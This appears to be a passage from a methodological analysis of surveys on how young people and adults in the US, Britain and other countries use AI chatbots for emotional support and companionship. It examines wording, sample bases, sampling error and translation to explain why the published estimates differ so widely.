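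If the share of chatbot users seeking emotional support had stayed at October's 18 percent, growth in the number of users by March would have raised the share of all teens only from 12 to 13 percent. For change over time to explain the rest of the gap, the share of users seeking support would have had to rise to about half by March. Common Sense Media's survey in spring 2025 had also found 12 percent for emotional support, so there was no sign of rapid growth before Pew's survey. This evidence is weak, because that survey's question also differed from Pew's. Common Sense Media plans to repeat the AI census every year, and if it keeps the wording, the second round will give the first good measure of change.

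#### The parents in between

Both surveys reached children through a parent, which explains little of the gap but may distort both figures. Of the 2,067 eligible parents in Pew's sample, 449 (22 percent) refused to let Pew contact their teen, nearly three times the number of teens who never started the survey or gave up partway. Strict parents may be more likely to refuse, and their children may use chatbots less than other teens, or more secretively. Common Sense Media doesn't report refusals separately, but its cumulative response rate was also low, at 4 percent.

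#### What the two surveys cannot separate

Scope, recruitment and growth in the number of users can't account for most of the 26-point difference. That leaves the item's wording, the answer format and a possible change in how existing users behaved. The two surveys can't separate these explanations, because every teen who read "emotional support" answered yes or no in the autumn, and every child who read "discussing your feelings" answered on a frequency scale in the spring. The wording of the schoolwork and fun items barely changed, so their results suggest that format and date matter, but scope also differed and probably affected those items more than the one on feelings. A split-ballot experiment with each combination of wording and format would show how much each contributes. Two teenagers reviewed Pew's questionnaire, and SSRS interviewed six children before the census about how they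 understood its questions, but neither organisation reports what the young people took the item on feelings to mean.

### What parents know and what they accept

Pew also surveyed a parent of each teen. Fifty-one percent of parents said that, as far as they knew, their teen used chatbots, compared with 64 percent of teens who said they did. Another 28 percent of parents weren't sure, 18 percent said no and 4 percent had never heard of chatbots.

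The 13-point difference does not measure how many parents are wrong. If just under half of the unsure parents had a teen who used chatbots, and every other parent was right, the unsure parents would account for the whole difference and no parent would be mistaken. Errors could also cancel out in the totals, if some parents wrongly said yes and others wrongly said no. Pew could check by comparing the answers within each parent-teen pair, but McClain and colleagues report only the totals.

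Parents of younger children report even less use. About one in ten parents of 5- to 12-year-olds told Pew that their child ever used chatbots, according to The Voice's *How parents manage screen time for kids, AI chatbots*. Even if all of those children were at least nine, only about 20 percent of 9- to 12-year-olds would be users by their parents' account. In the AI census, 58 percent of 9- to 12-year-olds said they had used a chatbot. The surveys had different dates and samples, and children and parents may define "chatbot" differently, but a gap that wide suggests that parents are a poor source for estimating how many young children use chatbots.

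Pew asked parents whether they would be okay with their teen getting emotional support from a chatbot, not whether their teen had done so, so there is no parental estimate to compare with the 12 percent. Fifty-eight percent said they would not be okay with it, 18 percent said they would and 20 percent weren't sure. It was the only one of the eight uses that a majority rejected. Casual conversation came next, with 45 percent against and 28 percent in favour, while 79 percent accepted searching for information.

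Most teens who confide in a chatbot may therefore be doing something their parents would dislike, and because Pew's survey reached them through their parents, some may not have admitted it. Differences between groups are consistent with this but don't prove it. Black parents were more accepting of emotional use than White parents (27 percent against 17 percent), and Black teens reported more of it. Parents with household incomes below $30,000 were also more accepting than better-off parents (30 percent against 16 to 18 percent). In the AI census, 49 percent of young AI users in homes with incomes below $50,000 had discussed their feelings with AI, compared with 28 percent in homes with incomes of $100,000 or more. Children whose parents mind less may confide in AI more, or they may only be more willing to admit it. Families with less money may also have less access to other help, which could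 affect both the parents' attitudes and the children's behaviour.

### The second census of 2026

The finding that 77 percent of teens had used a chatbot or companion in their free time comes from a second census, *The 2026 Common Sense Media Census: Tech and Media Use by Tweens and Teens*, which Common Sense Media (2026) released in October. It covers 1,211 children in the same age range as the AI census. The Youth AI Safety Institute, Common Sense Media's research arm for AI, led its article on the results with the finding that nearly half of 9- to 12-year-olds had used "an AI chatbot or companion". EconoTimes' *Survey Finds 67% of U.S. Children Ages 9 to 17 Have Tried* (2026) gives the exact figure as 49 percent and reports that the interviews took place between April 29 and May 11.

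The AI census had found 58 percent for the same ages only about six weeks earlier, when it asked about chatbots alone. The figure was 9 points lower when the question also included companions. Adding them should have raised the figure or left it unchanged, because anyone who had used a chatbot would still qualify.

The most likely reason for the 9-point drop among younger children is that the later census asked only about free time. Among 9- to 12-year-olds who used AI, 47 percent used it on a school device and 74 percent used it for schoolwork. A ten-year-old who has used Gemini only on a classroom laptop would count as a chatbot user in the AI census but not in the later one. But teenagers use AI for school even more, and their figure rose from about 73 percent to 77 percent. Sampling error could easily explain that rise, and the drop among younger children is only slightly larger than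 sampling error could explain, so the drop may be due partly to the free-time restriction and partly to chance. Over the whole age range, the two surveys almost agree, at 67 and 65 percent.

If many children used companion apps but no general-purpose chatbot, the broader wording should have captured them. The results show no sign of such a group, though the free-time restriction could hide a small one. Readers can therefore learn very little about companion use from the phrase "chatbot or companion." The 49 percent includes both a nine-year-old who has asked ChatGPT for jokes on a Saturday and one who talks to a Character.AI persona every evening.

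NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) turned this into a statement about present use, but the 65 percent had *ever* used AI in their free time. In all, a little under 40 percent did so at least weekly, including 47 percent of teens and 26 percent of 9- to 12-year-olds. NPR also reported that most kids used chatbots for companionship and emotional support as well as schoolwork. That claim comes from a different survey, of students at schools in programmes run by the JED Foundation, a mental health charity. Common Sense Media's own summary of the October census gives no figure for emotional use.

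## Youth surveys on mental health advice, coping and friends' use

Pew and Common Sense Media asked different questions at different times, so their figures can't show whether emotional use is growing. RAND, a US research organisation, offers better evidence because it asked young people nearly the same question twice in 2025.

### RAND: from 13 to 19 percent

McBain, Bozick and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*, surveyed 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21 in February and March 2025. They defined generative AI, named ChatGPT, Gemini and Snapchat's My AI as examples, and asked whether respondents had ever used it. They then asked users whether they had turned to it for "advice or help" when "feeling sad, angry, or nervous". Those who said yes made up 13.1 percent of the whole sample. The researchers chose everyday words so that twelve-year-olds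 could understand the question. They describe a yes as use for "mental health advice", although the question also covers everyday nervousness, such as before a driving test.

McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, surveyed 1,009 people of the same ages in November 2025, and 19.2 percent said yes. The paper appeared in JAMA Pediatrics in June 2026. RAND's accompanying press release, *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), described a rise of more than 40 percent over a year, but the two sets of interviews were only eight or nine months apart.

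Sampling error probably doesn't explain the rise. For two simple random samples of these sizes, the margin of error on the difference is

1.96 × √(0.131 × 0.869/1,058 + 0.192 × 0.808/1,009) = 0.032,

or about 3 points, and the rise was 6.1. If RAND's weights cost as much precision as Pew's did, the margin grows to about 4 points. It would reach 6.1 only if weighting made each survey about as informative as a random sample of fewer than 300 people. The size of the rise is much less certain, since a 4-point margin allows anything from 2 to 10 points.

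The unweighted counts show where the growth was.

| Age | February to March 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 to 14 | 6% (27 of 433) | 10% (23 of 229) |
| 15 to 17 | 11% (53 of 475) | 19% (83 of 448) |
| 18 to 21 | 22% (32 of 147) | 25% (78 of 315) |

The clearest change is among 15- to 17-year-olds. The first survey reached only 147 people in the oldest group, too few to be sure that the group changed.

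The second sample was also older. After weighting, 12- to 14-year-olds made up 30 percent of the first sample and 20 percent of the second. Their share should be about 30 percent, because they cover three of the ten years from 12 to 21. If the second survey had the same age mix as the first, its figure would fall from 19.2 to about 18 percent, and the increase between the surveys would fall from 6 points to about 5.

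#### Why repeating a question helps

If a third of the young people who have asked a chatbot for advice deny it or have forgotten, both of RAND's figures are too low by the same proportion, and the ratio between them is still right. Similarly, an error that adds the same number of points to both figures cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. Neither comparison is reliable if the question changes, because the error can change too. Someone who compared RAND's 13 percent from early 2025 with Pew's 12 percent from that autumn would conclude that growth had stopped, while someone who compared it with the 32 percent in Common Sense Media's AI census a year later would conclude that emotional use had more than doubled.

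McBain and colleagues acknowledge "slightly different wording" between RAND's two surveys. The second asked about "AI chatbots" instead of generative AI, added Character.AI and Meta AI to the examples, and added "stressed" to the list of feelings. (The paper's limitations section quotes the question without "stressed", but its methods section and RAND's press release include it.) A girl with three exams in one week may be stressed without being sad, angry or nervous. If she asked ChatGPT to help her calm down and plan her revision, she would have more reason to say yes to the second version of the question than to the first.

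The answers on frequency fit this explanation uncomfortably well. In the first survey, 65.5 percent of users sought such advice at least monthly, against 42.8 percent in the second. As shares of all young people, these are

0.131 × 0.655 = 0.086 and 0.192 × 0.428 = 0.082.

Monthly use therefore stayed at roughly 8 or 9 percent, give or take about 3 points, while the share who sought advice less than monthly rose from about 4.5 to 11 percent. The new users may have been beginners, but a broader question would also mostly add people with one or two borderline experiences. RAND's data can't separate the two explanations. Some respondents were also unsure of their own answers. McBain and colleagues report that three of the 112 users in the first survey chose "never" when asked how often they sought such advice.

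In *One in eight US adolescents and young adults use AI chatbots* (Dolan, 2025), Jonathan Cantor, one of the researchers, says surveys should keep including similar questions to track trends. Identical questions would be better. If RAND wants to add a feeling or a new product, a split-ballot experiment with the old and new wordings would preserve the trend and measure the effect of the change. Use among teenagers very probably grew during 2025, but nobody can say with much confidence by how much.

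#### Telling no one

The second survey also asked users whether they had told anyone. The 63.3 percent who had not make up about 12 percent of all young people. About 28 percent of users had told a friend, and 16 percent had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or doctor. The sample included only 184 users, so the 63.3 percent figure could be off by 7 points or more.

Cantor and Ryan McBain, the lead author, both emphasise in RAND's press release that adults are unaware of this advice. That matters if the advice is bad. But telling no one doesn't necessarily mean hiding it. Few people tell others what they type into a search engine, and more than half of these users sought advice less than once a month. RAND didn't ask why they hadn't told anyone. These users did report their use to RAND, and whether others conceal theirs from surveys is a separate problem.

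The press release also compares the 19.2 percent with the 19.8 percent of young people who received counselling from a professional. McBain and colleagues took the second figure from a government report and warn that the two aren't equivalent. The first can include someone who messaged ChatGPT just once when upset, while the second covers people in formal care.

### Surgo Health: one 12 percent with three bases

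Surgo Health, a US company that studies what drives people's health behaviour, ran its survey in October and November 2025, overlapping with RAND's second survey. According to MindSite News' *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health*, Surgo interviewed 1,340 people aged 13 to 24 online and by telephone, in English and Spanish. Its figure for using AI for mental health support was 12 percent, the same as Pew's for emotional support, but published accounts differ on which group that percentage describes.

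- The Jed Foundation's *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era* (2026), the announcement by the charity that worked on the study, gives it as a share of "youth reporting mental health struggles".
- MindSite News gives it as a share of AI users, who had struggles *and* used AI to deal with them.
- The Jed Foundation's *AI Can Be a Bridge to Care* gives it as a share of all the young people surveyed.

If the base is everyone surveyed, the figure represents about 160 respondents. If the base is AI users, who were 78 percent of the sample, it represents about 125, or 9 percent of all youth. If the base is young people with mental health struggles, the result depends on how many reported struggles. If 40 percent did, for example, about 64 respondents would have used AI for support, or 5 percent of all youth.

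The announcement's wording is the most specific, which counts in its favour, but another result from the survey makes it harder to accept. *How Teens and Young People Use AI Tools for Learning* (Vilcarino, 2026) reports that 10 percent of teens and young adults used AI daily or weekly to talk through something emotional or for mental health support. It would be odd if only about 5 percent had ever used AI for their mental health, though it is possible, because a person can talk through something emotional every week without reporting a mental health struggle. Until it is clear which respondents Surgo Health's 12 percent is based on, the figure shouldn't be compared with Pew's or RAND's.

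#### How to become a superuser

Surgo Health also classified 9 percent of young people as "emotionally entangled superusers". It did this by sorting AI users into six segments based on patterns in their answers, not by asking them whether they were emotionally entangled. The announcement describes the segments by how much their members used AI, how they felt about it and how well supported they were offline. It describes the superusers as emotionally vulnerable young people who turn to AI for connection and coping when support elsewhere falls short.

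The announcement doesn't say which answers Surgo Health used to sort respondents or what statistical method it applied. In any segmentation, the researchers decide how many groups to make and what to call them. With four segments instead of six, some of the superusers might have been grouped with the "worried strivers", which would have changed the 9 percent figure even if everyone's answers stayed the same. A segment can usefully describe a type of person, but its size doesn't measure prevalence the way a share of yes answers does.

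The superusers are 9 percent of all youth, not 9 percent "of all youth using AI", as MindSite News reports. The six segments of AI users add up to 78 percent, while 21 percent of youth had never used AI and 1 percent didn't know what it was. The superusers therefore make up nearly 12 percent of AI users. Two segments, skill-builders and "curious low-concern learners", used AI more than the superusers, who come fourth of six in the announcement's list, which is in order of increasing use. MindSite News nevertheless describes the superusers as the heavy users, as their name suggests.

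The same article reports that bullied youth were 3.6 times as likely to be in the superuser group. If Surgo Health used emotional vulnerability to define the group, part of that result follows from the definition, since bullying makes people vulnerable. Vilcarino also reports that 18 percent of Black youth used AI at least weekly for emotional support, compared with 6 percent of White youth. This comparison doesn't depend on how superusers were defined, because it concerns a behaviour. Black teens also reported more emotional use than White teens in Pew's survey.

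### The Jed Foundation: companionship or stress

The Jed Foundation also ran a much larger survey of its own, collecting answers from more than 5,500 middle and high school students between October 2025 and April 2026. NPR based its claim that most kids use chatbots for companionship and emotional support on this survey. It reported that nearly two thirds of the students used chatbots for schoolwork and also either as companions or when "stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed".

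That sentence combines several behaviours, which the foundation had reported separately in a preview in July. In it, The Jed Foundation (2026) gave these results:

- Nearly three in five students used AI when they felt sad, stressed or lonely.
- Nearly a third used it for advice about relationships or solving problems.
- More than one in ten talked to it for companionship.

The share of people who used AI in distress or for companionship equals the share who did the first plus the share who did the second, minus the share who did both. If "nearly three in five" used it in distress and "more than one in ten" used it for companionship, and these are taken as 58 and 11 percent, the combined share must lie between 58 percent, if every companion user also used it in distress, and 69 percent, if none did. The reported figure of nearly two thirds falls within that range. Almost all of it comes from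 the item on feelings, and companionship can have added at most about 11 points. A reader who mistook the combined figure for companion use would overestimate companion use about sixfold.

The item on feelings is itself a union, of different moods. Suppose that 20 percent of students use AI when sad, 20 percent when stressed, 20 percent when lonely and 20 percent when overwhelmed. If the four were independent of each other, the share who did at least one would be

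1 − 0.8⁴ = 0.59, or 59 percent.

In practice, moods overlap. Lonely students are often sad too, so the total would grow more slowly than that. But adding a mood to the list can't lower the true share, and adding a common one such as stress may raise it a lot. RAND's addition of "stressed" works the same way on a smaller scale.

The Jed Foundation's item also asks about using AI when stressed but doesn't specify the purpose, whereas RAND counted only respondents who had sought advice or help. A student who uses ChatGPT to finish an essay while worried about the deadline has used AI when stressed. In NPR's story, 17-year-old McKenzie Craig says she asks chatbots to help put her tasks in order when she is "overwhelmed with a bunch of tasks," which few people would call emotional support. Another teenager in the story, Arjun Sharda, kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be okay after a frightening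 chemistry test. The Jed Foundation's two-thirds figure covers both kinds of use.

Many students seem to have answered with schoolwork in mind. In the foundation's preview, more than half of students used AI for academics, and about the same share used it when sad, stressed or lonely. In Pew's survey, by contrast, more than four times as many teens had used chatbots for schoolwork as for emotional support. Anne Maheux, a psychologist who studies adolescents, told NPR that roughly as many kids now seem to use AI for emotional support or coping as for homework. The two shares may be similar largely because the question about feelings was so broad.

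The foundation also found that middle school students were more likely than high school students to use AI when sad, stressed or lonely. In RAND's survey, however, 15- to 17-year-olds were nearly twice as likely as 12- to 14-year-olds to have sought advice. Different samples may explain the contradiction, but the two questions may also have measured different behaviour.

#### Five and a half thousand students in 21 places

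The students came from 21 schools and school districts enrolled in the foundation's mental health and suicide prevention programmes. Schools may join because their students are struggling, or because they have the money and staff to take part. Their students may also have heard more about mental health than other students, which could make them more willing to report distress. A larger sample would not correct for these differences.

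The sample is also less precise than a random sample of 5,500 would be, because students at the same school share teachers, rules and sometimes the same school-issued chatbot. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the average number of respondents per school, here about 262, and *ρ* measures how alike students at the same school are, from 0 for no more alike than students picked at random to 1 for identical. Even if *ρ* were only 0.02, the 5,500 students would be about as informative as a random sample of 900. That is still enough for a decent estimate, but only for students in schools like these.

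The Jed Foundation's October announcement, *New JED Research Shows Link Between Teens' AI Use, Suicidal Thoughts* (2026), led with "more than half" of students using AI when sad, stressed, lonely or overwhelmed, and with the link between some uses and worse mental health. Kayla Anderson, who led the research, told NPR that the data can't show whether AI contributes to poor mental health or whether distressed students turn to AI. The question's wording may also create part of the link. Students who are rarely sad or lonely have few occasions to use AI in that state, so those who answer yes will tend to be unhappier than those who answer no, even if AI has no effect on their mental health.

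#### Two NPR headlines

Chatterjee (2026) reported the results for NPR on October 28 under the headline *Most tweens and teens use AI for schoolwork and emotional support*. The summary line below the headline put the share at four out of five teens. The foundation's July preview gives that fraction for students who used "some type of AI" for any purpose, but the summary line seems to apply it to schoolwork and emotional support together.

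Two days later, Chatterjee's longer story had the headline "Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots". The fraction was lower, even though the claim now covered every kind of use, because its basis had changed. Two thirds is close to the 65 percent in Common Sense Media's October census, while 90 percent of the Jed Foundation's students had used a chatbot. The second headline is better because it leaves out what the chatbots were used for. The story's summary line still described most kids as using them for homework and when stressed, lonely or anxious, which is closer to the foundation's question than "emotional support".

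### "You or a friend": the Center for Democracy and Technology

A survey question can also combine respondents' own use with their friends' use. *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025) reports a survey of 1,030 American high school students for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit that works on civil liberties. Students answered online between June and August 2025, and the researchers set quotas to match the sample to the national student population. The survey asked whether "they or a friend of theirs" had had back-and-forth conversations with AI for various purposes during the past school year. Forty-two percent said yes for each of mental health support, a friend or companion, and escaping from real life, and 19 percent said yes for a romantic relationship.

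The mental health item compared the support to what a guidance counsellor might give, which seems a higher standard than Pew's "emotional support or advice". It also covered only one school year, while Pew asked whether teens had "ever" used chatbots this way. Yet its estimate was more than three times Pew's 12 percent. The obvious reason is that the item also counted friends' use, which can raise an estimate greatly.

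Suppose that 2 percent of students have had a romantic relationship with a chatbot, and that each student knows ten others well enough to be told about it. A student can truthfully say yes if at least one of those eleven people has had one. If friends are no more alike than other students, the chance of that is

1 − 0.98¹¹ = 0.20.

When a question also counts friends' use, 20 percent of students could say yes even if only 2 percent had used a chatbot that way themselves. Any estimate of students' own use from the published figures therefore depends heavily on how many friends each student had in mind.

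| Friends whose use a student knows about | Own use if 19% say yes | Own use if 42% say yes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 42% |
| 1 | 10% | 24% |
| 3 | 5% | 13% |
| 10 | 2% | 5% |

The survey's figures on schoolwork suggest that students had fewer than ten friends in mind when they answered. Half had used AI for school themselves, and 64 percent said that they or a friend had used it for tutoring or feedback. Even if only 35 percent had used it for tutoring themselves, thinking of one or two friends each would be enough to reach 64 percent, and if they had thought of ten, nearly every student would have said yes. If students also thought of one or two friends when answering about mental health support, the 42 percent would imply that roughly 17 to 24 percent had sought it themselves, close to RAND's 19 percent for 15- to 17-year-olds.

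That agreement is encouraging but fragile. Students may hear about some uses from more friends than others. A classmate's chatbot romance could be talked about far more widely than help with schoolwork, so the figure for romance may include many reports of the same few people. Friends probably hear less about use for support, since only 28 percent of users in RAND's survey had told a friend. Friends also resemble each other, and where users are mostly friends with other users, including friends raises the total by less than assumed in the table. The figure is also 42 percent for three quite different uses, so students may have gone down the list giving the same answer.

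Asking about students and their friends in a single question may produce more honest answers if embarrassment leads many students to deny what they do. A fifteen-year-old who would never admit to a romance with a chatbot can say yes without revealing whether it was his own or a friend's. The result also shows how many students have encountered the behaviour, either first-hand or through a friend, which a school counsellor might want to know. However, it can't be used to work out how many students do it themselves. If all students answered truthfully, own use can't exceed 42 percent, but it could be far lower. The figure could also rise from one year to the next merely because students talked about their chatbots more openly. Asking how many close friends a student has, and how many of them have done each thing, would still spare students from disclosing their own use and would allow a rough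 estimate of prevalence.

Some reports of the survey also loosened or dropped the phrase about friends. *CDT Survey Research Finds Use of AI in K-12 Schools*, a press release from the Center for Democracy & Technology itself, changed "a friend of theirs" to "someone they know", a much wider group. Michigan Public's *1 in 5 high schoolers has had a romantic AI relationship* (2025) kept "or knows someone who has" in its headline. Landymore's article for Futurism, *An Astonishing Proportion of High Schoolers Have Had a “Romantic Relationship”*, mentioned friends in the opening paragraphs but not in the headline. Landymore later wrote that 42 percent of high schoolers reported using AI for friendship, mental health support or an escape from reality. This combined three separate items, each at 42 percent, and applied the result to students alone, though the items also covered their friends. The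 share who said yes to at least one item would be 42 percent only if the same students had said yes to all three.

The Center for Democracy and Technology could easily have measured the effect of the phrase "you or a friend" by asking half of the students about "you" and the other half about "you or a friend". This would also have produced an estimate of students' own use to compare with the 42 percent. Laird and colleagues split another question this way in the same research. They asked some respondents about "IEPs", the individual education plans that American schools write for pupils with disabilities, and gave others a version that also mentioned a second kind of plan. The answers were similar, so they combined them.

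## Surveys of adults and of young people across countries

Survey estimates vary as widely for adults as for teenagers. In Britain, estimates of the share of people who use AI companions range from 5 percent to about 80 percent. The highest estimate covers only 18- to 24-year-olds, but age explains only part of the gap.

### Companion platforms in Britain

In *Large Language Models in the UK*, Florence Enock and Helen Margetts asked adults whether they had ever used a chatbot "specifically designed to provide emotional support, friendship and conversation", giving Character.AI and Replika as examples. The question is unusually strict, because people who confide only in a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT should answer no. Even so, 20.2 percent of the sample said yes.

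Fewer than half of these people were regular users. About 15.6 percent of them used a companion once a week, 20.8 percent several times a week and 7.6 percent daily, which adds up to 44 percent. The share of the whole sample who used one at least weekly is

0.202 × 0.44 = 0.089, or about 9 percent.

The 1.5 percent of the sample who did so daily were only about 31 people.

The 2,002 respondents answered in December 2025 through Prolific, a website where volunteers sign up to take part in research. Enock and Margetts matched them to the UK population on age, gender and region, but the volunteers were much keener on technology than the public. Of the sample, 92.7 percent had used a chatbot, compared with 58 percent in a 2026 study by Ipsos for the BBC. Enock and Margetts warn that their overall rates of use are unlikely to represent the whole country.

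The Ipsos figure allows a rough correction. Suppose that Enock and Margetts are right about the share of chatbot users who have tried a companion, and that their sample merely has too many chatbot users. The national figure is then

0.202 × 0.58 / 0.927 = 0.126, or about 13 percent,

and weekly use falls from 9 percent to between 5 and 6. Even this may be too high, because people who join Prolific probably try new apps more readily than other chatbot users do.

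The survey by Kirk and colleagues also suggests that 9 percent is too high, since only 8 percent of their UK adults used AI weekly for companionship, social interaction or emotional support. Nearly everyone who visits a companion platform every week should be in that 8 percent, along with people who confide in ChatGPT. Weekly users of companion platforms should therefore come to well under 8 percent. (The 5 percent at the bottom of the British range is also theirs, and its base is unclear.)

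Enock and Margetts also asked what people used chatbots for, and reported the answers of those who used one at least weekly, about 68 percent of the sample. Of these regular users, 31 percent used chatbots for personal and emotional support, 25 percent for deep conversations and 14 percent for role-play. As shares of the whole sample, these are about 21, 17 and 10 percent. The item on support gave "asking for help with important decisions" as an example, so it could include people who used a chatbot to compare mortgages. However, the figures include only people who answered "occasionally" or "very often". Common Sense Media's AI census counted every answer except "never", which would make all three British figures higher.

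Emotional support and role-play also attracted different people. Men's odds of using a chatbot for support were 32 percent lower than other respondents', but their odds of using one for role-play were 51 percent higher. (Odds are the chance of doing something divided by the chance of not doing it.) A researcher who asked only about characters and role-play would conclude that emotional and companion use is more common among men, while one who asked only about support would conclude that it is less common.

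*Me, myself and AI* (Autonomy Institute, 2025) found that about 80 percent of Britons aged 18 to 24 had interacted with an AI companion. Younger people use chatbots more in these ways. Among Enock and Margetts's regular users, the odds of role-play fell by 23 percent with each extra ten years of age. If use of companion platforms follows the same pattern, and 20 percent is right for a 47-year-old (the sample's average age), the figure for a 21-year-old would be about 33 percent. The remaining gap of nearly 50 points must come mostly from what respondents counted as a companion, or from who answered. The Autonomy Institute defines companions as digital personas designed to simulate social relationships, which need not be on a character-based platform.

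The survey's other figures are easier to believe as descriptions of a habit. Roughly half of the young people who had used companions, or about 40 percent of the age group, were regular users. Two in five had used a companion for emotional advice or therapeutic support, which is 40 percent of the age group if the figure covers all young people and 32 percent if it covers only those who had used companions.

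### Adults in the United States

The broadest recent American estimate comes from Elon University and the Washington Post, who surveyed adults on YouGov's opt-in panel between May 18 and 22, 2026. According to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'*, 27 percent of adults who use the internet had what the university calls "significant emotional or social interactions" with general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini.

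*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from the Imagining the Digital Future Center, counts people as AI companion users for purposes ranging from amusement to romantic chat, so "significant" is a strong word for its qualifying test. A woman who asks Gemini to make fun of her husband's golf swing could qualify, and so could one who tells Gemini she loves it. As with the Jed Foundation's list of moods, each purpose listed can only add people to the total.

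The Imagining the Digital Future Center put the later questions to 1,000 people, all of whom had qualified as users, and reports a margin of error of 3.68 points. That margin applies to results among these users, not to the 27 percent, which is based on a larger group. If 27 percent of adults qualified, YouGov would have had to screen about 3,700 people to find 1,000 users.

According to Newsday, nearly a third of these users considered the chatbot they used most often to be a friend, and a little more than half did not. Nearly 4 in 10 agreed that they sometimes talked to AI to feel less alone. These users make up 27 percent of adults who use the internet, so about 9 percent of all adults online thought of a chatbot as a friend, and about 10 percent sometimes talked to one to feel less alone. Changing the definition from purpose to relationship therefore lowers the estimate by two thirds,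 from 27 to 9 percent, even though the same people answered both questions.

The figure for friendship was much higher among younger adults. Gallup, the Walton Family Foundation and Harvard Business Review surveyed nearly 2,500 Americans aged 18 to 28 in 2026. EMARKETER's *Study shows Gen Z relies on AI for work* reports that 23 percent had used AI as a friend and 10 percent saw it as a romantic partner. If those percentages cover only the 74 percent who had used a chatbot in the past month, the shares of the whole age group would be 17 percent for friendship and 7 percent for romance.

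EMARKETER's wording also uses different verbs for the two results. Someone who has *used* AI as a friend may have done so only once. *Seeing* AI as a romantic partner sounds like a lasting view, so it is surprising that as many as 10 percent said yes. If 5 percent of a sample carelessly clicked yes to everything, they would make up half of those who reported seeing AI as a romantic partner, but less than a quarter of those who reported using it as a friend.

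In September 2025 the polling firm Verasight asked 353 US adults what they had done in the past 30 days, and 3.4 percent said they had bought or subscribed to a companion AI product. That is about 12 people, so the true figure could easily be 1 percent or 6 percent. Verasight's *A third have told an AI something they haven't told the people* is titled after a far more common behaviour. Neither number is an estimate of companion use, because many people use companion apps without paying, and what people tell an AI but not other people may concern a rash or a salary.

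Pew's 2026 survey question for adults asked about opinion rather than use, so it can't show how common emotional or companion use is. Yam (2026), in *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, reports that more Americans think chatbots hurt than help people who turn to them for social and mental health support. This finding gives a reason to suspect that adults under-report such use, since someone who thinks most people disapprove of confiding in a chatbot may tell a pollster that they never do it.

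### One word in sixteen countries

Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed young people in 16 countries in the summer of 2026. Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that 82 percent had used AI to look up information, 68 percent had asked it for advice and 33 percent had used it as a companion. The advice figure is more than five times the 12 percent of American teens who told Pew they had used chatbots for emotional support, but the advice could have been about any subject.

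Gault puts the sample at more than 16,000, but *New youth study points beyond phones in New York’s mental health debate* (2026) gives the exact number as 15,925, or about 1,000 people per country. All were between 15 and 22. Gallup recruited volunteers online in 14 of the countries and interviewed random samples face to face in the other two, which makes those two harder to compare with the rest. A seventeen-year-old may not want to tell an interviewer at home that her closest confidant is a chatbot, though she might report it on her phone. Random samples also include young people who are rarely online and would never have joined a panel.

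Gallup reports its results on friendship as medians across the 16 countries. The median is the middle of the national percentages when they are ranked, so Australia counts as much as Brazil, which has far more young people. If the 33 percent is also a median, about half of the countries had a higher figure and half a lower one. That would not mean that a third of the world's young people, or even a third of the 15,925 respondents, use AI as a companion.

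The median probably overstates companion use among young people in the United States, Britain and Canada, because they use AI relatively rarely. Only about 20 percent of them used it daily, compared with around 35 percent in Japan and Italy and almost 40 percent in Brazil. Nearly half had used it no more than a few times in the past month. However, people who use AI rarely can still use it for company.

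#### What "companion" means

The meaning of the 33 percent changed even in English. Gault first writes that a third of the young people "had an AI companion" and later that they "used it as a companion". Having a companion suggests returning to a particular character or chatbot. A student who once asked ChatGPT to keep her company during a night shift has used AI as a companion but would be unlikely to say she has one.

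Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) uses the stronger verb, "have", to describe a different survey. Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, found that more than a third of adolescents and young adults in 11 countries said they had an AI companion. Most of this group said it was easier to open up to the AI than to certain friends or family members, which is consistent with having a companion. Both surveys' estimates are about a third, but they agree only if respondents took the two verbs to mean the same thing.

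Translation adds to the problem. Antipov (2026) wrote in *Алгоритм выслушает, но не спасёт*, a Russian news report on the Gallup survey, that 33 percent had used AI for friendly conversation. The phrase is natural in Russian, but it is closer to Pew's item on casual conversation than to companionship. Antipov was translating a finding rather than a questionnaire, but anyone who writes a questionnaire for Brazil, Italy, Japan and Poland has to make the same kind of wording choice, which affects the answers.

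The obvious dictionary translations of "companion" all have additional meanings or associations. Italian *compagno* can mean a classmate or the person one lives with, and Brazilian *companheiro* can also mean a live-in partner. Polish *towarzysz* was the Communist Party's word for a comrade. The Japanese loanword *konpanion* usually means a hostess at parties and trade shows. A good translator would avoid the worst of these, but the alternatives also change which uses people report. More people will say they have used AI as "someone to talk to" than as "a friend", and even fewer will say "a partner".

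Differences between countries are hard to interpret. Almost half of young Australians who used AI as a companion rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12 percent in Poland. Polish users may get less out of it. The Polish wording may have been looser, and so included casual users who had little to rate highly. Or Poles may give top marks less often in general. Gallup could check the last explanation because it also asked about the quality of human friendships. If Poles also rate those much lower than Australians do, the gap is weak evidence that AI companionship differs between the two countries.

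Gault quotes the researchers as warning against comparing ratings of AI companions too directly with ratings of human friends, because young people may expect different things from each. The same caution applies to comparing ratings between countries.

Researchers can test a translation by giving people in every country the same short story and asking them to classify it. The story might say that Ana tells ChatGPT about her day most evenings and would miss it if it were gone. Respondents then say whether she uses AI as a companion. If 80 percent of Australians and 50 percent of Poles say yes, the word has a narrower meaning in Poland, and this explains part of any gap in reported use. The method adds one question per story. It doesn't correct for differences in how honestly people report their own use, because the question is about Ana.

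The Digital Wellness Lab's *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (2026) is a smaller survey, with the advantage of a public questionnaire. It covers nearly 3,000 teens aged 13 to 17 in Brazil, France and the United States. The lab included attention checks and warned respondents that they wouldn't be paid if they failed them. These checks catch bots and people who click at random, but they can't detect whether attentive teens in different countries understand a word differently.

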